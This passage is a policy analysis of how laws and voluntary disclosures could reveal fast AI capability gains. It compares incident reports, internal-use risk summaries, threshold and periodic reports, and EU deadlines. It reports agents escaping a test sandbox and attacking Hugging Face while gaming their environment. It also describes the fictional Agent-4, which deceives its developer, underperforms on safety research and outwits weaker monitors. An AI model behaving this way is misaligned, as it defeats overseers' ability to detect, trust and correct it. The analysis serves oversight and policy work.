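Kokotajlo predicts that a company that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) will try to keep it secret because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and a shutdown by the government. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result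 is a superhuman system that its owners wrongly believe is obedient. If it did obey them, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

### The proposal of October 2024

Kokotajlo gave a first answer in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), written with Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center. They had disagreed about SB 1047, which Newsom had just vetoed, but both were deeply uncertain how fast AI would progress. Both also thought the public needed to know what companies were building in order to debate AI policy sensibly.

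Their first measure, the most relevant to capability gains, would have a developer disclose "when a frontier lab first observes that a novel and major capability" has been reached, "as measured by the lab's own safety plan". The developer would reveal only that its model had the capability and could keep the method secret. It could also remain anonymous if the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made the announcement.

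The other three measures would help outsiders interpret the news. Companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They would also publish their safety cases (arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe), with sensitive passages removed. No regulator would have to approve these documents. Employees who reported legal violations or extreme risks would have the whistleblower protections proposed in SB 1047.

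The four measures could be laws or voluntary commitments. The duty to disclose new capabilities resembles the threshold trigger that California legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025. Under either, a company's model could become an excellent AI researcher without the company having to disclose it, if its safety plan does not mention research ability.

### What the AI Futures Project has asked for since

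In the April 2025 essay, Kokotajlo called for company heads to promise not to train AGI in secret. He also wanted voluntary commitments and government rules that would make secrecy impossible without breaking them. He wrote the demands as sample pledges for a company to make:

- Once its models reach a set score on certain tests, the company will post "a public leaderboard with our internal SOTA on all capabilities metrics of interest". SOTA, short for "state of the art", here means the best results of its internal models.
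- At least 10,000 outside researchers will get "API access to all models that we are still using internally". They could send the models questions and tasks under heavy monitoring, but could not copy the weights.
- The company will keep an up-to-date safety case "explaining to the public why we don't think we are endangering them", and employees may criticise it publicly without the company's approval.

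These demands go well beyond the 2024 proposal. The leaderboard would cover every capability of interest, and the researchers could check the company's claims by using the models themselves. Kokotajlo called the list his "current stab" at a policy and said he was less confident in it than in his general argument against secrecy.

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh on the group's blog, proposed giving Congress more direct access through a joint select committee. The committee would spend two years investigating what AI companies were doing and could subpoena confidential information. Most of the group's staff tentatively agreed with the post, but it was not an official position.

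AI Futures Project published its most ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. It is a recommendation written as a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The plan would force AI companies to be more transparent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group favours "total research transparency", in which companies would immediately make nearly all their code, experiments and training runs public but keep the model weights and some training data secret.

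*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes an example from the scenario set in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results toward a model that could learn on the job. Companies and non-profits around the world notice at once and argue about the danger in public. The American and Chinese presidents eventually agree to ban the technique, before the model exists and before anything has gone wrong.

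The plan also lists more modest policies for the near future. One, according to the same essay, is to limit the gap between the models companies use internally and those available to everyone else.

### Signs that a developer could report

"Fast progress" is too vague for a reporting rule. The table breaks it down into five measurable signs, each with an invented example.

| Sign of a capability gain | What a developer might report | How it could mislead |
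|---|---|---|
| A jump in test scores | A new model solves 70% of a set of hard problems, up from 30% | The model may have seen the answers in training |
| Longer tasks completed unaided | It completes half of the tasks that take an expert 40 hours, when its predecessor managed only 10-hour tasks | Test tasks are often tidier than real work |
| A measured speed-up of AI research | Experiments that took the company six weeks now take two | The company may also have bought more computing power |
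| A danger threshold crossed | The model can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon | Each developer sets its own threshold |
| A widening gap between internal and public models | The internal model is eight months ahead of the public one, up from three | Comparing models in months requires a disputed estimate of the normal pace |

Ball and Kokotajlo relied on the danger threshold. The other signs all appear in some form in IFP's much longer list, which includes internal models' performance on long, messy tasks, the rate of discoveries, and the gap in test results between internal and public models.

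A research speed-up is the hardest of these to measure, because many things affect how quickly a laboratory works. IFP suggests measuring it indirectly, through changes in the number of human researchers, how often people review or correct the AI's work, and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. If a company's models did harder tasks while its staff corrected them less often, that would be stronger evidence than a single test score. IFP would also ask the company's researchers for their impressions, which are subjective but might reveal a change before the statistics did.

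### Who would be told, and how soon

The proposals differ most in who would receive the information. Kokotajlo wants the public to have it, while others would give some of it only to officials. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, 2026) offers a framework that developers could use for both public documents and the private periodic reports that new laws require.

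| Proposal | Who is told | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | The public, possibly without the developer's name | When the developer first observes a major new capability |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | The public, with model access for at least 10,000 researchers | Once a model reaches a set test score |
| Marsh, 2025 | A joint committee of Congress | When the committee asks |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | The public | Immediately and continuously |
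| IFP, 2026 | Mostly the public, with some sensitive details for the government only | No fixed time |
| Anthropic's transparency framework | The public | When a company deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one |

None of them sets a limit in hours or days, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. "First observes" raises the same difficulty as "discovers" in California's law, because a model can acquire an ability during training that goes unnoticed until somebody tests for it. If a developer tested its internal models every three months, it could disclose a capability the day it was observed and still be three months late. A rule based on observation therefore also needs a testing schedule.

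Anthropic's trigger would come later than Ball and Kokotajlo's. As its framework is worded, a company using a model only internally would not have to publish anything about it until deployment, however much the model sped up the company's research.

The proposals also differ on whether the law should require disclosure. Kokotajlo wants regulation or executive orders as well as promises. IFP wants companies to publish capability data voluntarily, and would legally require public disclosure only of information about managing risks. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that existing voluntary commitments to share information with the federal government would probably prove insufficient as transparency became more costly for companies (CNAS, 2025). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, suggests more hopefully that openness about internal systems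 could be part of partnerships that benefit both companies and governments.

### The dispute over disclosing capabilities

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify competition and that the winner might be whoever cut the most corners on safety. He now believes that rivals will race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and that China's government will learn about American progress through spying. He cites the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

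This reply works better for governments than for companies. A rival American laboratory probably cannot spy as well as the Soviet Union did, and news of a breakthrough might persuade it to move staff and computing power to the same problem. Keeping the method secret, as Ball and Kokotajlo suggest, would slow imitators, but even an anonymous notice would reveal that the breakthrough was possible.

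More recently, the AI Futures Project has proposed that companies also publish their methods, so that none gains much by finding them first. This could reduce the incentive to race if every leading developer had to do it, so the group proposes it as part of an agreement between the United States and China. If only one company published its methods, it would be helping its competitors.

Disclosure could also help thieves by telling them when a developer has a model worth stealing. Kokotajlo accepts that some "bad actors" would learn things sooner, but he expects companies and the White House to exaggerate this drawback. IFP thinks leading companies in both countries already understand most industry-wide technical measures. It would consider withholding details of breakthroughs that foreign companies have not made.

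The risk of theft is a serious objection to total research transparency. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic advances would leak under that system, compared with 14% under its most secretive alternative. It accepts the leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret AI projects. Theft is a much weaker objection to a notice that gives only a test score and a date.

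Some capabilities are dangerous to announce even if the method is kept secret. If a developer disclosed that its model could break into a widely used operating system, attackers would find out at the same time as the people responsible for fixing it. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* therefore asks who should know about such capabilities first, and advises developers to give cyber defenders the advantage. Developers could do this by warning defenders confidentially before notifying the public, but until the public notice only a small group of insiders would know, which Kokotajlo wants to avoid.

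False alarms are harder to rule out, because even good measurements can conflict. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while the research group Epoch AI found no recent speed-up in its independent data as of August 2026, according to IFP. An alarming notice could also lead to a bad law, such as the broad bans on new data centres that IFP worries about.

Ball and Kokotajlo argue that secrecy poses the same danger, because a misinformed public could pass "clueless laws" or fail to act when it should. Their measures would not require anyone to stop work after a disclosure, so a mistaken notice would do limited direct damage. A developer could further reduce the confusion by reporting several signs together and stating how uncertain each one was.

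The AI Futures Project also concedes that companies may avoid research that could embarrass them if they have to publish the results. A disclosure duty that begins when a developer observes a capability gives the developer the same reason not to test for it. Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would partly solve this because they could run tests that the company had avoided. Independent evaluators currently have much less freedom. The supportive essay *Total research transparency would be nice* complains that groups such as METR have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish.

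Even accurate and timely disclosure does not settle what to do next. The critical essay on *AI 2040* welcomes more public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that the plan has no procedure for resolving disagreements about what the public learns. In the 2031 example, the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until one gives way. An author of the plan replied that even this would be a significant improvement on the present.

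### Support from people with longer timelines

The case for transparency does not depend on short timelines. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, and Arvind Narayanan have argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. In a proposal in FAS's *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond*, Kapoor and two colleagues call on Congress to create a safe harbour that would legally protect researchers who test AI systems in good faith. They argue that companies deter independent researchers from exposing flaws.

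Kokotajlo wants early notice of models that outsiders cannot use, because he thinks a few months of secrecy could be decisive. The safe harbour would help researchers find flaws, particularly after deployment, when the public is already exposed to them. It would be useful even if AI progressed slowly, but it would not by itself reveal a powerful model that a company kept for internal use.

Others base their argument on how the companies behave now. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* describes an index that scores developers' transparency on matters such as their training data and how they monitor released models. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late. Customers and researchers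 have reason to object to such gaps whether or not AGI is near.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that because views differ on whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, policymakers need evidence to decide whether further regulation is justified. People can accept this argument whatever their timelines, which makes disclosure easier to agree on than what should follow it. According to Transformer, Ball still opposed President Trump's 2026 executive order creating a 30-day review period for AI models because he thought it was preparing the way for a licensing system. Kasten called the review period a "reasonable compromise" but thought the bigger question was how much the government would learn about models in internal use.

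## Whether an incident report can reveal a fast capability gain

Neither California nor New York requires an incident report just because a model has become much more capable, so officials would have to infer the gain from a report about something else. California's legislators expected SB 53 to help them keep up with AI progress, and its findings cite a need "to track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks. Short-timeline forecasters want that kind of warning too.

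That can work if all of the following are true:

1. The capability gain produces an unusual event.
2. The developer notices the event.
3. The event fits the legal definition of a critical safety incident.
4. The report contains some information about what the model can do.
5. The report reaches someone who can act on it in time.

### Gains that cause no event and events that nobody notices

More capable models can do more things that nobody planned. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect incidents such as break-ins to become more frequent and consequential as AI improves. The attack on Hugging Face fits this expectation because it took considerable skill. The agents needed at least three previously unknown security flaws, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

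Skill was only part of the cause, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. The company had also switched off some safeguards for the test. An equally skilled model with different training might never have attacked anyone, and then no incident report would have revealed what it could do.

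The fictional scenario *AI 2027* describes a much larger gain that causes no obvious event. The company OpenBrain builds Agent-4, a model better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 secretly has different goals from its developer, but it does not try to escape. It gains more by appearing obedient, because OpenBrain will then trust it to design the next model. A truly obedient model would cause no incident either, so officials could not tell from a lack of reports whether a developer had a safe model, a deceptive one or no new model.

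The developer is best placed to notice when something unusual happens, because it keeps the logs and can run automatic monitors on thousands of agents at once. OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert two weeks before the attack, but staff let the test continue. KQED reports that Hugging Face then detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with OpenAI's testing.

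OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would look for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This monitoring would help them notice break-ins, but a model could become much more capable without breaking into anything.

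Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. In *AI 2027*, copies of an older model, Agent-3, check every line of code that Agent-4 writes, but Agent-4 is much smarter. OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4 only through indirect signs. When they add random noise to copies of it, its results on some safety research improve, which suggests that it had been underperforming on purpose. If real models developed this way, developers would be most likely to miss the largest capability gains.

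### Whether the event would qualify

Some conduct that accompanies a capability gain would fit the definition. For example, a model that has become better at hacking and deception may deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates greater catastrophic risk. A press release on the California State Senate website suggested that SB 53 covers more than this, giving "major cyber-attacks" as an example of what developers would have to report. But a press release cannot broaden a statute, and OES decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold.

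Agent-4 would be a harder case. OpenBrain would not have to file an incident report merely because it had built a model better than every human researcher. But its safety team writes a memo with evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. The evidence comes from the experiments with noise and from probes, which are tools for finding signs of particular thoughts in a model's internal activity. The probe results suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to.

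A model that deliberately fails at safety research is deceiving its developer. It may also be subverting the developer's monitoring, because some of that research is meant to improve monitoring. The increase in risk would be easy to show, since OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity.

In New York, the memo might give enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which would start the 72-hour deadline. In California, OpenBrain could argue that it had discovered only a suspicion. Its leaders take a similar view in the scenario, where the evidence is circumstantial and the probes sometimes give false alarms. New York's wording suits this case better, but a report under either law could describe the suspected deception without mentioning how much faster the company's research had become.

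A federal contract could also prevent a report. Where SB 53 strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, the contract prevails. OpenBrain has a contract with the Defense Department. If such a contract prohibited a developer from discussing its models with state officials, California might have no right to a report.

### What officials would learn, and when

An honest explanation of why a deception increased catastrophic risk would often mention what the model can do. But the four required items do not include test results, and early accounts are often incomplete.

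OpenAI's public account grew for weeks. By the end of July, the company had found that its agents had reached more outside services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). These included the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI still had not disclosed some matters after it published its technical report in August, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was under much more public pressure to explain itself than a developer filing a confidential report would be.

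Experts may still learn little about capability from a full account. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI argued that hacking tests and expert assessments had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. It thought a more important discovery was that a model had done so just to cheat on a test. If that is right, incident reports are better evidence of how models behave than of how capable they are.

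Some officials could make good use of a report. OES is gaining expertise and now employs Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*. In *AI 2027*, the President and his advisers have seen OpenBrain's models, but the public first hears of Agent-4 when a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. If OES had received a report and forwarded it, state legislators might have learned of the danger sooner.

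OES does not have to forward the reports it receives and cannot order a developer to stop. In September 2026, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws respectively, asked AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as writing that the pace of progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". Singer and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates its own development.

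### An illustration with invented probabilities

A chain of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier steps had succeeded, the chance of all five succeeding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% figure is illustrative, not an estimate.

If the event has only a 20% chance of fitting the legal definition and the other four steps stay at 80%, the chance of a useful warning falls to about 8%. A shorter deadline might raise the chance that the report arrives in time from 80% to 95%, but the overall chance would still be only about 10%. If legislators instead widened the definition so that the event had an 80% chance of qualifying, the overall chance would return to 33%. With the definition unchanged, the overall chance could not exceed 20% even if every other step were certain.

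This calculation assumes that each capability gain causes only one incident. A much more capable model might cause several. With ten independent incidents, each with an 8% chance of leading to a useful warning, the chance of at least one warning is about 57%. But incidents at the same company are unlikely to be independent. If the definition excludes one break-in because nobody was hurt, it will probably exclude similar break-ins too.

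### The best case for incident reports

Incidents can reveal conduct that planned tests miss, because a test measures only what its designers thought to look for. ExploitGym was not designed to measure whether hundreds of agents would organise an attack together, so an official who saw only the test scores would not have learned that they did. OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, calls the attack "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

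The attack also led OpenAI to reveal a model the public might otherwise never have heard of. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Because OpenAI never intended to release the second model, the transparency report required by SB 53 would not have covered it.

In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the attack was driven mainly by an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". If "scale" refers to the model's size or the computing power used to train it, OpenAI had produced a more capable model without making it much larger. Officials who tracked only computing power could miss such a gain.

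Because of the incident, two METR employees and Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises trying to understand independently how the agents had behaved. Outsiders do not usually get this kind of access when a company releases a product.

These benefits came from voluntary public disclosure, not from SB 53. A confidential report that covered only the four statutory items might not have mentioned the more capable model. Even the public announcement was vague, since an official could not tell from "even more capable" whether the improvement was slight or dramatic.

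### Three capability gains from 2026

Another way to test the argument is to check whether any known capability gains led to an incident report. The first example comes from Anthropic, which measures the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models lead under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so outsiders have reason to treat the exact figures with some caution.

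The rise did not require an incident report because it involved neither harm nor deception. The public learned of it in September, when Anthropic voluntarily published the figures, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The company had also volunteered an earlier sign in June, when it disclosed how much of its code Claude was writing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

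Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, also rose quickly. The best score by a frontier model was about 0.5% when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September, according to results published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. A high score is not an incident, so neither developer had to report its score.

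The foundation published Astra's score on the day OpenAI launched the model, so the score does not show how long OpenAI had been using a model that good. A capability report could also easily mislead, because a score can rise without any improvement in the model. In the same announcement, the foundation reported that the unchanged model scored 99.9% when connected to the test with different software, which included features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its working memory.

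OpenAI's safety thresholds provide the third example. In February, the company treated a new model as having "High" hacking ability for the first time. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached "Critical", the next level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached "Critical", and it began releasing the model two days later.

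The public therefore had almost four weeks' notice, and crossing the threshold did not require an incident report. A report on the Hugging Face attack would probably not have revealed this gain either. OpenAI said on 28 July that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in the attack, so Astra was presumably not involved.

| Capability gain | Incident report due for the gain? | How the public learned |
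|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% | No | Anthropic published its own measurements in September |
| The best ARC-AGI-3 score rises from about 0.5% to 63% | No | The ARC Prize Foundation published the scores |
| GPT-6 Astra reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking | No | OpenAI announced the possibility in August and confirmed it in September |

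These examples show that a large gain can occur without anything that either law counts as an incident. They cannot show how often developers keep gains secret, because all three became public. Developers may also be more willing to publicise impressive results when they have a product to sell.

### Deadlines and the pace of progress

Models can keep improving while officials wait for a report. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles roughly every four months, or 122 days. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(d/122) in d days. The growth is therefore:

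- about 2% in 3 days, New York's deadline;
- about 9% in 15 days, California's deadline;
- about 67% in 90 days, roughly the default interval between internal-use risk summaries.

A developer whose model could complete 40-hour tasks at the start could have one that completes 41-hour tasks after 3 days, 44-hour tasks after 15 days and 67-hour tasks after 90 days. With the seven-month doubling time that the Institute for Progress gave, growth over 15 days would be only about 5%.

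These calculations assume that progress is smooth, but a developer may make a sudden advance when it finishes training a model or finds a better method. If task length doubled overnight and the developer took 15 days to report it, officials would be unaware of the whole doubling for those 15 days, rather than the 9% growth expected with smooth progress.

The calculations also leave out the time it takes to notice an incident and understand it. In late May, according to The Next Web, an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox. The company traced the attack on Hugging Face about eight weeks later. If task length doubles every four months, it would grow by about 37% in those eight weeks, compared with about 7% in the 12 days between California's deadline and New York's.

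Reporting deadlines would matter much more if AI greatly accelerated research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. The company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress (better designs and training methods) every week. At that speed, it would make about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress in 15 days.

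Overall progress would be slower than this. Earlier in the scenario, about half of normal AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. When AI makes algorithmic progress 10 times as fast, overall progress is therefore only about 5 times as fast. Applying the same weights to a 50-fold algorithmic speed-up gives an overall speed-up of about 25. This figure is not in the scenario, and the real one could differ if the two sources combine less simply.

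METR (2025) asked forecasters about a milder case, in which developers make six years of progress in two. It measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The table shows how much ordinary progress would fit into each period at these speeds.

| Speed compared with ordinary progress | In 3 days | In 15 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
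| 3 times, METR's case | 9 days | 45 days | 9 months |
| 5 times, overall progress in *AI 2027* in June 2027 | 15 days | 2.5 months | 15 months |
| 25 times, estimated overall progress in September 2027 | 2.5 months | 1 year | 6 years |
| 50 times, algorithmic progress only in September 2027 | 5 months | 2 years | 12 years |

The table assumes each speed lasts for the whole period. This assumption is least plausible for the highest speeds over 90 days, because in the scenario OpenBrain is expected to reach the limits of Agent-4's design soon.

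Critics also doubt that research could speed up so much. They argue that researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so extra AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. *AI 2027* already allows for some of this delay, which is why its enormous workforce achieves only a 50-fold speed-up. At Anthropic, by contrast, people have become the slowest part of the process as Claude writes more code, because they still have to review it, according to The Next Web.

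At the present pace of capability gains, the trigger for a report usually matters more than the deadline. If California cut its limit from 15 days to 3, officials would hear about qualifying incidents slightly sooner. They would still receive no incident report about Anthropic's research or Astra's hacking ability, because neither gain triggered a report. If developers had to report the gains themselves, officials would get information that the present rules don't provide, even with a 90-day limit.

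With a 25-fold overall speed-up, a 90-day limit would be far too long, and the 12 days between a 3-day and a 15-day deadline would bring about ten months of progress at the ordinary rate. Legislators would need both a short deadline and a suitable trigger. Under the present definition of a critical safety incident, OpenBrain could report every incident within an hour and still not have to disclose how fast its research was moving.

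## Reporting duties that do not wait for harm

Both laws already contain one reporting duty that applies even when nothing has gone wrong. Large frontier developers must regularly send the state an **internal-use risk summary** of what they have found about the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. Legislators who want earlier warnings could strengthen this duty or require reports on near misses, reports on dangerous capabilities, or progress reports at fixed intervals.

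A hypothetical case makes these options easier to compare. On 1 February 2027, a large frontier developer finds that an unreleased model can complete research projects that would take a skilled person three weeks, up from two days for its predecessor. The new model follows its instructions, hides nothing and has harmed nobody, so neither state requires the developer to file an incident report.

### The internal-use risk summary

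In California, subdivision (d) of Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to summarise for OES any assessment it has made of these risks. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to OES in writing. Section 1422 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets a developer request a different schedule, but DIGIT has to agree to it.

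The Department of Financial Services wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. A summary covering the research model would therefore be due in New York by 30 April, 88 days after the discovery. In California, a developer that had chosen to report every six months might send nothing until 30 June. OES could object that six months is unreasonably long, but the section gives it no procedure for imposing a shorter schedule.

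Even New York's schedule is slow compared with recent AI progress. A finding from 1 January could reach DIGIT as late as 30 April. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of task models can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, the developer's best model could handle tasks nearly twice as long by 30 April.

Both states exempt the summaries from public records requests, and California requires OES to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". New York lets DIGIT forward the summaries to other government bodies. California's law, in the text published by AGORA, lists incident reports and whistleblowers' reports among the documents OES may forward, but not these summaries. OES is part of the Governor's office, so the Governor's staff might qualify for access, but legislators and federal officials probably would not. California's annual public report covers only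 critical safety incidents, so it would not include the research model.

The larger weakness is that neither statute prescribes any tests. Both refer to "any assessment", so a developer that assessed nothing during a quarter can argue that it has nothing to summarise. The developer's safety framework limits this argument, because it must cover how the developer assesses risks from internal use, and the developer must follow it. But the developer writes the framework, and if it commits to an assessment every six months, every second quarterly summary could be empty.

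The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI has complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic wrote the framework to supplement its older safety policy. If Calvin is right, state lawyers would struggle to show that a thin internal assessment had violated the framework.

An assessment can also be too easy. If the longest test task takes a person eight hours, the research model and its predecessor might both complete nearly all the tasks, and the summary would show no change. Because the statutory definition of catastrophic risk does not list research ability, a developer might also test the model for help with weapons and hacking, find little, and never mention that it can do three weeks of research.

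### Near misses and security failures without injury

A near-miss rule would require a report when a safeguard failed in a way that could have caused serious harm. Suppose the research model sends an internal program a request for the password to a data centre's power controls. An engineer has switched off the filter that should block the request, but a colleague notices and cancels the password before the model uses it. The rule would require the developer to report what failed and how staff caught it.

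Existing incident collections mostly leave out events that have not caused harm. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm but covered only tangible harms from deployed systems. New York's original RAISE Act would have filled part of this gap because, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered failed controls and unauthorised access.

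The events of 2026 are good evidence for such a rule. OpenAI's staff noticed agents using an unauthorised message board more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the law had required developers to report near misses within 15 days, OES could have asked questions in June or, with suitable legal powers, warned other developers.

The main drawback is that staff would have to judge what could have happened. A blocked request for a password might have been harmless or the start of an attack. A vague rule would produce either many trivial reports or few reports at all, depending on how cautious the company's lawyers were.

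A rule limited to frontier developers would also miss failures elsewhere. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent incident reporting that covers open models and AI agents. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads between devices on its own. Frontier developers might not see such a worm, in which case they could not report it.

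A near-miss rule would not require a report on the research model on 1 February because no safeguard had failed. Officials would hear about the model only after something like the password request, and the report might describe the broken filter without mentioning three-week research projects.

### Capability thresholds

The law could instead require developers to report when a model reaches a set level of ability. California and New York already require large developers' frameworks to cover the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. But a developer must publish a summary of its test results only when it deploys the model. A threshold rule could require a notice soon after the test, as the category that California's legislators dropped from SB 53 would have done.

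If the rule set a threshold of one week's unaided research and a 15-day deadline, the developer of the research model would have to report by 16 February. Officials would learn directly from the notice that the model had become more capable, while they still had time to ask for further tests or study the developer's safeguards.

If developers set their own thresholds, one that wants to avoid attention could choose a high threshold, or none at all for research. Legislators could prevent this by setting a common threshold, but it would soon be out of date, and they would have to choose a test that models could not pass by memorising answers. An agency with the power to update the threshold could do so faster than a legislature.

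Test results near a threshold are also uncertain. If a model completes 48% of the tasks in one test and 53% in the next, a developer could argue for weeks about whether it has passed a 50% threshold. The rule could avoid this delay by requiring a notice as soon as the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI used this standard voluntarily when it announced GPT-6 Astra's possible hacking ability in August 2026. This standard would produce some false alarms, but the notice could explain the uncertainty.

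### Reports at fixed intervals

A periodic rule would require every large developer to report the same measurements on the same dates, whether or not anything unusual had happened. The internal-use risk summary already has fixed dates but no standard measurements. A stronger version could require the results of specified tests on the best internal model, the number of times staff had to correct it, and the share of computing power the company devoted to automated AI research.

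With regular reports, nobody has to decide whether an event qualifies. Officials would notice at once if one were missing, but when they receive no incident report, they cannot tell whether an incident occurred. They could also compare successive reports and ask, for example, why a developer that used 5% of its computing power for automated research in one quarter used 30% in the next.

The disadvantage of periodic reports is that officials learn of capability gains late. If a gain can happen at any time, they wait on average half the interval between reports, plus the time allowed for preparing the report. For New York's quarterly summaries, that is about 45 days plus 30, or 75 days. Monthly reports due 10 days after the end of the month reduce the average to about 25 days, but each developer has to prepare twelve reports a year instead of four.

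The table shows how each duty would handle the research model.

| Duty | Would it reveal the gain? | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Present incident report | No | None |
| Present internal-use risk summary in New York | Only if the developer's assessment covers research ability | 30 April |
| Near-miss report | Only if a safeguard also fails and the report describes the model's ability | Depends on the failure |
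| Threshold report with a 15-day deadline | Yes, if a research threshold exists | 16 February |
| Monthly report with set research tests | Yes | 10 March |

A threshold report is the fastest for this case, but a monthly report would also catch a steady rise that crossed no threshold. The two work well together because a developer could use the same tests for both. Near-miss reports reveal weak safeguards even when a model's abilities have not changed.

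### Europe's deadlines by type of event

The European Union has a wider duty to report incidents than either state. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, describes the code's deadlines as tiered by severity. The code sets these limits for a first report, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

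| Type of event | Limit | Is an injury necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days | Only for the health category |

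The code sets the shortest deadlines for events that can spread quickly, so a death has a longer deadline than a disrupted power grid. It also covers a model that exfiltrates its own weights. If hackers stole a model's weights without hurting anyone, a developer following the code would report the theft within five days, but neither American law would require an incident report.

If the five-day limit had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July. But the AI Act's duties cover models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how they apply to a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

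Under the code, developers should also update their reports at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California and New York let developers decide whether to send updates. But Europe's incident rules would not cover the research model either, because a gain in ability is neither a breach nor a harm.
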